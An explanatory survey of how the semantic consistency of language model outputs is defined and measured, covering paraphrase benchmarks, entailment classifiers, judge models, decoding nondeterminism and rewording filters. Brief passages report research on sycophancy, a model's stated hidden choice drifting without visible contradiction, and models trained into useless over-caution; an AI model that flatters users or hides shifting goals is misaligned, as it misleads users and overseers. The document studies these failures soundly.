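# How the semantic consistency of language model outputs is defined and measured

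## What semantic consistency is

A language model, the kind of program behind systems such as ChatGPT, is semantically consistent to the extent that the meanings of its outputs are related in the way its inputs require. In the simplest case, two questions with the same meaning should get answers with the same meaning. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) reports a failure of this kind in BERT-large, a 2018 Google model that fills gaps in sentences. The model was tested on the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a seventeenth-century Dutch statesman. It correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" with Amsterdam, but it completed "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" with Madagascar and "Adriaan Pauw is a ___-born person" with Luxembourg. A user who tried only the first wording would have seen no sign of the inconsistency.

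Giving the same answer to the same question is only one form of consistency. A consistent model must also give opposite answers when asked whether Amsterdam lies north of Brussels and whether Brussels lies north of Amsterdam. The idea also covers long conversations, where a later statement should not contradict an earlier one, and a model's explanations of its own answers. Researchers have never settled on one definition, according to the literature review *Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), but most of the work began with reworded questions.

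### How a model arrives at an answer

The text that a user or a test program sends to a model is the prompt. Most current models respond to it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) writes it like this:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

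Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.99% at 0.1.

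Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A common variant is nucleus sampling, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as a draw from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a chosen threshold. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and operators usually get it by setting the temperature to zero. Pauw's three birthplaces were each the model's top-ranked choice, so they did not result from random sampling.

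### How two answers can relate

Comparing answers requires a few terms from logic. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" entails "Pauw was born in the Netherlands", but not the reverse. Two statements are semantically equivalent if each entails the other. They contradict each other if they cannot both be true, as with "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" and "Pauw was born in Madagascar". Many pairs of statements are unrelated in these ways. For example, "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" neither entails nor contradicts "Pauw had children". Elazar and colleagues counted answers naming two different cities as contradictory, but not answers naming a city and its country.

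Checking thousands of answer pairs by hand is impractical, so researchers use other models to do it. An entailment classifier is trained to label whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. A judge model is a general language model instructed to decide whether answers agree or are correct. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used both in *Same Question, Different Answers* to check whether their reworded questions kept the original meaning. The judge model answered YES or NO, and the entailment classifier then had to find entailment in both directions between the original and the rewording.

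A third tool is the text embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts close in meaning get similar lists. Embeddings are quick to compare, but they capture only how close two texts are, and close texts can contradict each other. For example, "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" contradicts "Pauw was born in Rotterdam", though the two sentences differ only in the city.

### Accuracy, identical wording and determinism

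A model can be consistently wrong. BERT-large named Microsoft, not Yahoo, as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues print. They also scored a baseline that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answer for that type of fact. Because its answer never changed with the wording, it was 100% consistent, but it was 23.1% accurate.

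At least for questions with a single right answer, a model that answers correctly under every wording must also be consistent. But ordinary accuracy figures are based on one wording per question, so they don't show whether the model would answer correctly under other wordings.

Semantic consistency also differs from identical wording. In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) give the example of "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which share no words but broadly agree. Even this judgement is difficult, because someone can love cats and prefer dogs. Identical answers can also contradict each other, as when a model answers "yes" to both of the questions about Amsterdam and Brussels.

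Determinism, the property of always giving the same output for the same input, causes the most confusion, partly because greedy decoding seems to guarantee it. Models often return different texts for the same prompt under greedy decoding, although in theory they should not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which a large open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

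The texts differed because servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then follows from a different word. When the engineers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller demonstration with one prompt under five batch arrangements. Four produced the same text, and the fifth diverged at the 58th token. This shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does.

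The Feynman texts fail a test of determinism but pass a test of semantic consistency at the point where they diverge, since Queens is part of New York City. The opposite case matters more to users: a model can give identical output each time it receives the same prompt, yet change its answer when someone rewords the question. Researchers therefore need two quantities. Repeat agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when the identical prompt is sent again. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) measures this on multiple-choice questions, where answers are easy to compare because each is a single letter. Rewording agreement is how often a model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question.

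Faghih and colleagues measured rewording agreement with greedy-style decoding to keep out chance variation. They tested 13 models on four sets of questions and graded the answers. In the worst case, a very small model on school mathematics, the grade changed with the wording on 47% of the questions. For GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, the share ranged from 8% on harder mathematics to 30% on short factual questions. Newer models have since surpassed all of these. The Feynman experiment suggests that server noise could have caused some of the changes, and only measuring repeat agreement on the same questions would separate it out. However, noise is unlikely to account for most of a figure like 30%.

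### From single words to free text

Methods for measuring consistency grew out of an attempt to measure what language models know. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) tested how many facts a model had picked up from its training text. Their test, LAMA, turned facts from sources such as Wikidata, a public database, into sentences with a gap, like "Dante was born in ___". The Wikidata portion covered 41 relations, such as birthplace, employer and official language, with one hand-written template for each. BERT-large ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in that portion.

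Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates sometimes did better or worse, and concluded that their scores were a lower bound on what the models knew. They defended using a single template by comparing the model to a database. If a database stores a relation as "works-for", a search for "is-working-for" returns nothing, but this isn't considered the database's fault. That is a fair defence of a test of knowledge, but Elazar and colleagues thought it conceded too much by accepting that a question has to be worded in a particular way. Language models are attractive as a replacement for databases because people can ask questions in their own words.

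ParaRel is a collection of 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 templates per relation and an average of 8.63. It combines the LAMA templates with the sound ones from an existing automatic collection, others found by searching Wikipedia, and the rest written by hand. Graduate students compared a sample of the new templates with the originals and judged them to be paraphrases in 95.5% of cases.

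Elazar and colleagues calculated the consistency score on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. They scored relations with several right answers separately and called the result "determinism", using the word in their own sense. Greece, for example, borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names one under one wording and the other under the next has made no mistake. For each relation, the model had to choose from a list of possible answers, such as cities for a birthplace. The consistency score was the share of template pairs that got the same answer. For one Nissan car, BERT-large named Nissan as the maker under one wording and Renault under two others, so only one of the three pairs agreed, and its answer was wrong.

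The best model, BERT-large, averaged 61.1% for consistency, with scores ranging from 92% on the capitals of places to 44% on who owns what. It was right 48.1% of the time on the original LAMA templates, but it was right under every template for only 29.5% of the facts.

The list of permitted answers made the task easier, which raised the 61.1% figure. But some of the templates are loose paraphrases, which can lower it. For example, a person can be native to a place without having been born there, and a model that responded to the difference would lose points. Loose paraphrasing doesn't explain all of the inconsistency, however. Even when two templates shared their grammar and vocabulary and differed only in things like tense or word order, BERT-large gave the same answer to both only 78.7% of the time.

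ParaRel could compare answers by checking whether two words were identical, because every answer was a single token. Petroni and colleagues had imposed that limit in LAMA because longer answers depend on many decoding settings, which obscure what the test is meant to measure. The limit became unworkable with models that write whole sentences. In *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022) kept the pairwise comparison but replaced the check for identical words with a function that estimates whether two answers agree in meaning. They tried several functions, including a paraphrase detector, an entailment classifier and a similarity measure based on embeddings. For their questions, they assembled 3,962 rewordings of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

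Semantic consistency is harder to measure in free text. Two long answers can agree on one point and conflict on another, so even people need a rule for what counts as agreement. The decoding method also matters far more. For the same questions, the paraphrase detector rated the small model OPT-2.7B consistent on 37.6% of answer pairs under greedy decoding and 14.2% under nucleus sampling. The tool that measures consistency is now a model too, and its mistakes directly affect the score.

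Under greedy decoding, the embedding-based measure gave every model a score between 88.8 and 92.3, while the paraphrase detector gave the same models scores from 17.1 to 62.2. The embedding scores reflected that the answers were about the same topic. Raj and colleagues also had three volunteers label 903 pairs of answers. The entailment classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the volunteers' labels, compared with 0.32 for simple word overlap. This clearly favors comparing meanings, but the answers came from one small model, and a correlation of 0.70 leaves considerable room for error.

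### The steps of a measurement

Tests of semantic consistency have become more varied since 2022, but they follow much the same steps. The researcher first chooses the relation that should hold between the answers, which may be sameness of meaning, opposition or something looser. The researcher then prepares test questions that stand in the matching relation, since a rewording that changes the meaning should get a different answer. After collecting the model's answers, the researcher judges whether they agree, in pairs or in groups, and uses a formula to turn those judgements into a score. The researcher then examines how the score varies with rewording, with logically related questions, over long texts and conversations, and between explanations and behaviour. The last step is to assess how well the score serves as evidence that a model is correct or trustworthy.

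## Deciding which answers should agree

Researchers have to decide which answers should agree, and in what sense, before they can score a model's consistency. Two teams can report different scores for the same answers if one requires the answers to have the same meaning and the other only requires them not to contradict each other.

### Definitions in use

Even a single paper can contain more than one definition of consistency. Elazar and colleagues first describe it as invariance, where a model's behaviour stays the same when its input is reworded without a change in meaning. Their formal definition is looser and only requires that predictions not contradict each other. Their score is stricter than the formal definition because it counts two answers as agreeing only if they are the same word. These differences probably mattered little in ParaRel, where the model chose from a fixed list of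 comparable answers such as cities, but they matter a great deal in free text.

Rabinovich, Ackerman and colleagues (2023) give the most common definition in *Predicting Question-Answering Performance of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*. They define a consistent model as one that produces semantically equivalent outputs for semantically equivalent inputs. In their example, three questions about the occupation of the journalist Stevie Cameron should all get the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Faghih and colleagues used essentially the same definition in 2026.

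*BECEL* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022) uses a definition that covers more than rewording. It defines consistency as the ability to make coherent decisions that do not contradict the model's "belief", meaning whatever the model treats as true. The paper divides consistency into semantic, logical and factual consistency, and divides logical consistency into four kinds. In the table, $f$ stands for the model's answer to an input.

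| Kind | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | $f(x) = f(y)$ if $x$ and $y$ mean the same | Two wordings of a question get the same answer |
| Negational | If $p$ is true, not-$p$ is false | "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" get different words |
| Symmetric | $f(x, y) = f(y, x)$ | Whether two sentences are paraphrases does not depend on their order |
| Transitive | If $X \to Y$ and $Y \to Z$, then $X \to Z$ | If a spaniel is a dog and a dog is a mammal, a spaniel is a mammal |
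| Additive | If $f(x) = f(y) = c$, then $f(x + y) = c$ | Two reviews labelled positive are still positive when joined |

Factual consistency is not in the table because it compares an output with known facts or a source document, so it overlaps with accuracy. Jang and colleagues also left it out of their benchmark, reasoning that good tests for it already existed.

They regard semantic consistency as necessary for every task, but the logical kinds of consistency apply only to some. Negating a sentence doesn't always change the right answer. A news item about the footballer Son Heung-min's new contract belongs under Sports whether or not he signed it. Symmetry also has exceptions, because entailment can hold in one direction only. "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" entails "Pauw was born in the Netherlands", but the reverse is not true, so an entailment classifier should not give the pair the same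 label in both directions.

Rewording tests and negation tests also measure different things. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, BERT-large changed its answer after a rewording in only 16.5% of cases, but it failed to change its answer in 77.3% of cases when the researchers reversed a question's meaning. A model whose answers depend little on wording will do well on a rewording test even if it doesn't recognize that the two versions mean the same thing, and a negation test can detect this.

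Novikova and colleagues divide consistency into formal types, which follow rules of logic, and informal types, which cover everything else, such as moral consistency. They found that authors often make up a definition for their own study or give none, and that some of these definitions contradict each other. Errors can also appear when later authors restate a definition. Zhang, in *Taxonomy-based CHECKLIST for Large Language Model Evaluation*, lists the four logical types but describes negational consistency as giving the same prediction for a statement and its negation, which Jang and colleagues count as a failure. The error doesn't affect Zhang's own results, which rely only on the additive type, but anyone who built a negation test from that description would score it backwards.

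Moral questions often have no answer that everyone accepts, so researchers can't measure accuracy on them, but they can still measure consistency. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 moral questions, had a model reword each one five times, and collected answers from 11 models. They then generated a "rule of thumb" for each answer, which is a short principle the answer seems to follow. For the answer that it is never worth fighting a losing battle, the rule might be "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win." The score depends on whether the rules match across the rewordings.

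Two pieces of advice can agree without sharing any details if only their underlying rules are compared. However, the rule is inferred from the answer afterwards, and the procedure doesn't show that the model used it. Bonagiri and colleagues also narrow their definition of consistency from the ability to keep non-contradictory moral values across different situations to following equivalent rules in similar situations. A model could therefore get a perfect score while condemning lying to a friend and approving of lying to a stranger, as long as it did so under every wording.

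### A general form

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a formula that covers most of these definitions. If some relation $R$ holds among the inputs, then a matching relation $S$ must hold among the outputs:

$$\phi(x, y) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } R(x) \text{ is true and } S(y) \text{ is false} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ stands for a group of two or more inputs, and $y$ for the model's outputs for them. A result of 0 means the model is consistent on that group, and −1 means it is not.

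When $R$ does not hold, $\phi$ is 0 whatever the model answers, so a model cannot be inconsistent across unrelated questions. A tester should therefore average only over inputs for which $R$ holds. If a model fails on 5 of 10 related pairs, its average is −0.5, but adding 90 unrelated pairs would change it to −0.05 even though the model is the same.

Rewording is the simplest case. $R$ holds when two questions mean the same, and $S$ holds when their answers do. "Adriaan Pauw was born in ___" and "Adriaan Pauw is native to ___" satisfy $R$, at least on a normal reading. BERT-large answered Amsterdam to the first and Madagascar to the second, so $S$ fails and $\phi$ is −1. Pres and colleagues call this kind of consistency invariance and write it as $f(g(x)) = f(x)$, where $g$ is a change to the input that should not change the output. They treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with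 the user, the same way. The two inputs contain the same question but reveal different user opinions, and the answer should not move towards the user's opinion.

In other cases the output should change in a particular way. This is equivariance, written $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$, where $g$ is the change to the input and $g'$ is the corresponding change to the output. For example, swapping the cities in "Does Amsterdam lie north of Brussels?" should change the answer from "yes" to "no".

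Pres and colleagues apply the idea to a model that has learned a new fact. In their example, developers train a model to accept that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, because the two statements contradict each other. If the model repeats the new claim but doesn't change its other answers, the training has failed in an important way. The claim is false, since Japan has had several emperors after Meiji, but that doesn't affect the test.

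For this case, Pres and colleagues define $R$ as "the two statements contradict each other" and $S$ as "the two verdicts contradict each other", so one verdict must be "true" and the other "false". This works when one of the statements is known to be true, as it is here. It is too strict as a general rule, because two contradictory statements can both be false. If Pauw had been born in Rotterdam, a model would be right to reject both Amsterdam and Madagascar. It is safer to require only that the model not accept both statements.

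The formula can also be extended to a model's statements about itself. One input is a question about how the model behaves, and the others test whether it behaves that way. Suppose a model's answer is that it would refuse one request but fulfil another. The tester sends both requests, and $S$ holds if the model's responses match that answer. Testing a statement such as "My accuracy on math questions is about 70%" requires many questions and a score that reflects the size of the error, since a true accuracy of 68% would be a much smaller miss than 30%. It also requires an answer key, unlike the other examples.

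The framework does not determine what $R$ and $S$ should be. Pres and colleagues, who propose it mainly as a way to train models, consider the objection that the framework only moves the difficulty to choosing the relation. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing a consistent response. This reply is convincing for Pauw's birthplace, where nearly everyone would choose the same relation, but less convincing when reasonable people would choose different ones.

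### Same meaning or no contradiction

For reworded questions, the main choice of $S$ is between a strict standard, which requires answers to be semantically equivalent, and a weak one, which requires only that they not contradict each other. In 2023, Raj and colleagues scored the same answers by both standards.

The strict standard, which requires two answers to entail each other, separates answers that most people would say agree. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) reports on sentence pairs that people had labelled for both paraphrase and entailment. Among the pairs labelled as paraphrases, annotators found entailment in both directions for 64%, in only one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%. The strict standard would therefore have rejected more than a third of the paraphrases. A weak standard that rejects only contradictions would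 have accepted them all, since none were labelled as contradictions.

Answers of different lengths are especially hard to compare. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". Across 1,000 such pairs, entailment classifiers gave an average similarity of only 0.29. The low score is partly due to classifier error, because these two sentences entail each other once the question is known. But even a perfect classifier would separate "Paris" from "Paris, which lies on the Seine", since the short answer doesn't entail the long one.

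Hoche and colleagues propose judging equivalence relative to the question, so that two answers agree if they answer it with the same fact. Extra detail about the Seine then makes no difference. Most users seem to care about this kind of agreement. However, the researchers trained their tool with a method that assumes all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is true for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Which country borders Greece?", where "Albania" and "Bulgaria" are both correct.

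The weak standard, by contrast, is too lenient, because it accepts answers that have little to do with each other. "Pauw was born in Amsterdam" and "Pauw was a statesman" do not conflict, but a user who asked where Pauw was born would not consider them the same answer. A model can also avoid contradiction by never committing to an answer. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might learn in training to be so cautious that it is consistent but useless.

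A model can give consistent answers about a choice while changing what it says the choice is. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told a model to choose secretly from ten things and answer yes-or-no questions about its choice. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy what it had chosen. In their illustration, the choice changes from an Arctic bear to a panda, while every answer so far is true of both animals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, changed its stated choice at least once in every game. In the version that used named things rather than numbers, it did so on about 23% of turns, yet a judge model found no contradictions in its answers.

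Luo and colleagues interpret this as a hidden goal that drifts. The model may also never have made a choice, since it was not allowed to write one down, and may have named something that fitted the conversation whenever it was asked. The test can't easily separate these explanations. Either way, checking the visible answers for contradictions would have missed the problem. Asking the same question twice and requiring the same answer revealed it.

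### Hard cases

Suppose a user asks a model when a bridge opened, using three different wordings, and it answers "1943", "1947" and "the 1940s". Under the strict standard, none of the three pairs agree, so the score is 0%. Under the weak standard, only "1943" and "1947" conflict, so two of the three pairs agree and the score is 67%. Both scores are defensible, since all three answers are equally good if the user wanted the decade, but "the 1940s" is incomplete if they wanted the year.

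The bridge example also shows why the weak standard is awkward for sorting answers into groups. "The 1940s" is compatible with both 1943 and 1947, so it could join either group, and the result may depend on which answer the program reads first. Equivalence avoids this, because if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) follows earlier work in requiring entailment in both directions before two answers can share a group. Under this rule, however, "the 1940s" counts as just as different from "1943" as "1947" does. Rabinovich and colleagues found the same pattern with occupations, where their entailment classifier gave a score of 0.588 from "german politician" to "politician" but 0.075 in the other direction.

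Refusals are harder to classify. "I can't help with that" neither entails nor contradicts "Amsterdam", so the two agree under the weak standard but not under the strict one. If a model answers "Amsterdam" under two wordings and refuses under eight, it scores 100% when the tester uses the weak standard or discards refusals. If refusals count as agreeing only with other refusals, 29 of the 45 pairs agree, and the score is 64%. For a question about a dangerous chemical, whether the model answers at all may matter most, and discarding refusals would hide it. It seems best to report the refusal rate separately and say how refusals count toward the score.

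When a question is ambiguous, the first problem is with $R$. "Who won the World Cup in 2019?" has at least three correct answers, because the United States won in women's football, South Africa in men's rugby and England in men's cricket. A model that names a different one of these teams under each wording has said nothing false, but a program that compares the answers will find a contradiction. If one of the rewordings mentions rugby, the questions no longer mean the same thing and the answer should change. Many researchers avoid the problem by choosing their questions carefully. Rabinovich and colleagues, for example, wanted questions that call for a single short answer. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they are little help in judging how a model handles the ambiguous questions that users often ask. A good model might point out the ambiguity every time, which would also be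 consistent.

Sometimes the reply should depend on who is asking. A child who asks what insulin does might be told that it helps the body use sugar, while a doctor might get an account of receptors and glucose transport. These replies are inconsistent under the strict standard. They are consistent under the weak one, but so is a reply to the doctor that leaves out everything useful. Pres and colleagues suggest an intermediate standard for users with different needs or values. Replies to people in the same group should agree on the content that matters for the task, while replies to different groups may differ in ways that suit each group. They add that users should state their own group, and the model should not guess it from traits such as race or sex.

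The tester has to decide which facts about a user should affect the answer. A person's profession can reasonably affect the vocabulary and detail of a medical answer, but it shouldn't affect what the answer says about whether antibiotics work against a cold. For many requests, people will disagree about which differences are acceptable, and the consistency score will reflect the tester's choice.

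New evidence can justify contradicting an earlier answer. If a model says that a shop is open on Sundays and the user then pastes in a notice that the shop closed last month, the model should change its answer. The later input contains information that the earlier one did not, so $R$ doesn't hold, and a test that only searched the conversation for contradictions would wrongly penalise the model. If the user only writes "Are you sure? I think you're wrong", the user has given an opinion but no evidence, and changing the answer looks more like sycophancy. Real conversations include many cases in between, such as a user who claims to have seen the notice but can't produce it.

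In creative writing, people often want the answers to differ. Someone who asks for five story ideas doesn't want the same idea five times. Novikova and colleagues list creativity and adapting to users among the possible benefits of inconsistency. But some relations between answers should still hold. All five replies should be story ideas, and a character who is an only child in a story's first chapter should not have a sister in the third, unless the plot explains it.

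### What "self-consistency" can mean

Papers use the word "self-consistency" in different senses. The best-known refers to a procedure that Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). The procedure samples many chains of thought (the reasoning that a model writes before its answer) for one question and keeps the most common final answer, which *LLM Post-Training* (2025) describes as effectively a majority vote. With 40 samples per question, it gave better results on arithmetic than a single chain produced by greedy decoding.

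The vote is meant to get more answers right, and the question is never reworded. The majority can still be wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work by Bahuguna in which voting backfired on hard questions.

Pres and colleagues use the same word for agreement across related inputs, which is close to what most papers in this field call consistency. In research on explanations, the word usually means that an explanation fits the answer it accompanies. For example, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) edits a model's explanation to support a different answer, and calls the explanation faithful if the model switches to that answer when it reads the edited version. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests which only compare a model's outputs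 with each other measure self-consistency and cannot establish how the model reached its answer.

Consistency can also mean that a model agrees that its own output meets the condition it was asked to meet. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) test this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers its own question. Some models rewrite the question successfully but then choose another option.

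A single paper can mix these meanings. Novikova and colleagues first use "self-consistency" for explanations that stay stable across similar inputs, and later for the fit between a model's reasoning and its final answer. The difference matters because a model can do very well in one sense and very badly in another. If it answers "18" in all 40 samples for one wording of a problem and "26" in all 40 for another, the vote is unanimous for each wording, but the answers to the two wordings never agree.

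## Writing questions that mean the same

A rewording test works only if all the wordings of a question ask for the same thing. Otherwise, a model can lose points for reading a question correctly. Even a few faulty rewordings can change a ranking. *FormInv* reports that a check of MathCheck, a published set of reworded mathematics problems, found 4 faulty rewordings in 129 groups of problems. Removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

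### Where the wordings come from

People can write rewordings by hand, as Elazar and colleagues did for part of ParaRel. These rewordings are usually reliable, but they take time to write, so the sets stay small. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested safety filters on two hand-written sets, each with 15 to 18 ways of saying the same thing, such as declining to answer. For the rest of their study, a small language model wrote and checked the rewordings.

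Templates like ParaRel's let researchers check a paraphrase once and use it in hundreds of questions, but a loose paraphrase, such as "native to" for "born in", introduces the same error into all of them. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, used rules to reword yes-or-no questions by swapping in synonyms or antonyms, or by adding phrases that seek agreement. Many models answered "yes" more often when those phrases were added. Such phrases also show which answer the user hopes for, so a changed answer may reflect sycophancy.

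Language models can write thousands of rewordings cheaply, but the quality varies. In *FormInv*, 47% of the rewordings generated by varying the connectives, the words that link the parts of a statement, were wrong. *VWEN* (2026), a study of paraphrasing in Vietnamese, found that some models answered a question when asked to reword it. One model did this for 23% of questions, and an answer from another model passed the automatic check on meaning. Checking that the output is a question would catch most of these cases.

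A tester can also keep the words and change the layout, for example by labelling the options 1 to 4 instead of A to D. This is unlikely to change the meaning, but it can cause the scoring program to misread the answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gave small models five versions of each prompt and excluded the version with a changed format from its measure of robustness. On one set of questions, that version's results depended on how the scoring program handled the format. Translation is another kind of rewording, though it also tests the model's command of the other language.

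### Rewording the question or the instruction

Most test prompts contain both a question and an instruction, such as "Answer with one letter". Rewording the instruction tests something different from rewording the question.

Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, reworded only the instruction, which asked models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and reply in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. Eight models received the original instruction and three rewordings, three times each, to show how much variation was due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B gave usable JSON in 98.6% of its replies to the original and 31.2% of those to one rewording, while another rewording had almost no effect. The category it chose usually stayed the same. Counting every unusable reply as a changed answer would have made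 the model's sorting look far less consistent than it was.

Reworded instructions also need to be checked for changes in meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies rewordings of the instructions given to judge models. The versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.93. Because embeddings can miss a change of meaning, three annotators also judged whether both versions in each pair required the same evaluation task.

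Rewording the content of a request can also change the form of the reply. A model that answers "Positive" when asked to label a film review may respond to a rewording with a paragraph about the review's tone. Liu and Meng call this output-mode collapse in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse* (2026). They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and tested five small models at temperature zero. For tasks that called for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies to the variants contained the correct label anywhere. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell outside the permitted answers. The two shares add up to 100%, with no separate share for replies that gave a permitted but wrong label, so the 78% may include some of these.

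The type of task predicted the collapse better than the model did, which suggests that testers can prevent some of it through prompt design. If a rewording omits the instruction to answer in one word, a longer reply isn't a model error. A tester who wants to study only the effect of rewording the question can repeat the format instruction word for word in every version, and count format failures separately from changed answers.

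### The filters of Faghih and colleagues

Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to write their rewordings. Each request included either a tone, such as formal or casual, or a randomly chosen tip, such as reordering the clauses or using safe synonyms. The rewordings then had to pass three filters.

The first filter removes near-copies. A program counts the words that the rewording shares with the original, divides by the length of the shorter text, and keeps the rewording only if the result is below 0.8. Because it divides by the shorter length, a rewording that repeats the whole original and adds "Please tell me" scores 1 and is removed. But the filter ignores meaning, so it keeps a rewording that changes the meaning if it uses enough new words.

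GPT-4.1-mini, the judge model, then checks that the rewording keeps the meaning and adds or removes no conditions. This can catch a change in meaning even when most of the words match. However, the same model wrote the rewordings, so it may repeat a misreading when it checks them. It was also one of the 13 models tested, and its score may be inflated because the set contains only wordings it judged equivalent.

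The last filter uses the entailment classifier to check whether the original and reworded questions entail each other, with a threshold of 0.75. This helps catch a dropped condition, because a statement with fewer conditions often entails the original or follows from it, but not both. Strictly speaking, questions can't entail anything, because they are neither true nor false. The classifier labels them anyway, but there is less reason to trust these labels than its labels on statements.

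Suppose the original question is "Is the bridge closed to trucks on Sundays?" and the model produces four rewordings. The table gives the actual word overlap of each with the original, and the results the other two filters should give if they work as intended.

| Rewording | Word overlap | Judge model | Two-way entailment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is the bridge shut to trucks on Sundays?" | 7/8 = 0.88 | – | – | Rejected |
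| "Can trucks cross the bridge on Sundays?" | 5/7 = 0.71 | NO | – | Rejected |
| "Are trucks banned from the bridge?" | 3/6 = 0.50 | NO | One direction only | Rejected |
| "On Sundays, are trucks banned from the bridge?" | 5/8 = 0.63 | YES | Both directions | Kept |

The version with "shut" means the same as the original but is too similar to test much. "Can trucks cross the bridge on Sundays?" is about the same fact, but the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". A judge model asked only whether both questions seek the same information could reasonably answer YES, since answering one also answers the other. Faghih and colleagues guard against this by also asking whether the two questions can be "answered the same way". A tester could keep this rewording by requiring the opposite answer, which might be worthwhile because Takayama and colleagues found models particularly vulnerable to antonyms.

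"Are trucks banned from the bridge?" drops the condition about Sundays. A complete ban entails a Sunday ban but not the reverse, so a classifier that checked entailment in only one direction might have accepted this version. The surviving version is also imperfect, because a bridge can be closed for repairs without anyone banning trucks. Most rewordings are open to a similar objection.

### Errors that get through

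Five annotators judged whether the questions in each of about 1,250 pairs asked for exactly the same thing. They agreed with the automatic filters on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, 96.9% from SimpleQA (short factual questions), 94.6% from MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and 92.4% from GSM8K (school mathematics).

These figures are good for single pairs, but each GSM8K question had an average of 8.44 rewordings. If 7.6% of rewordings are faulty and the errors are spread at random, the share of questions with at least one faulty rewording is about half:

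$$1 - 0.924^{8.44} \approx 0.49$$

The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on difficult questions, and a faulty rewording doesn't always change the answer. But the estimate shows how much faulty rewordings can affect a score that requires the same answer under every wording.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure in which a second judge model had to approve each rewording. This raised agreement with the annotators on GSM8K to about 97.7%, and the overall pattern of results stayed the same. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the weaker models' results barely changed. For GPT-4.1-mini, the share of questions on which the original wording and the majority of wordings led to different results fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. This drop represents only about a dozen questions, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o showed smaller drops too. Faulty rewordings probably matter most when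 testing strong models, which make few mistakes of their own.

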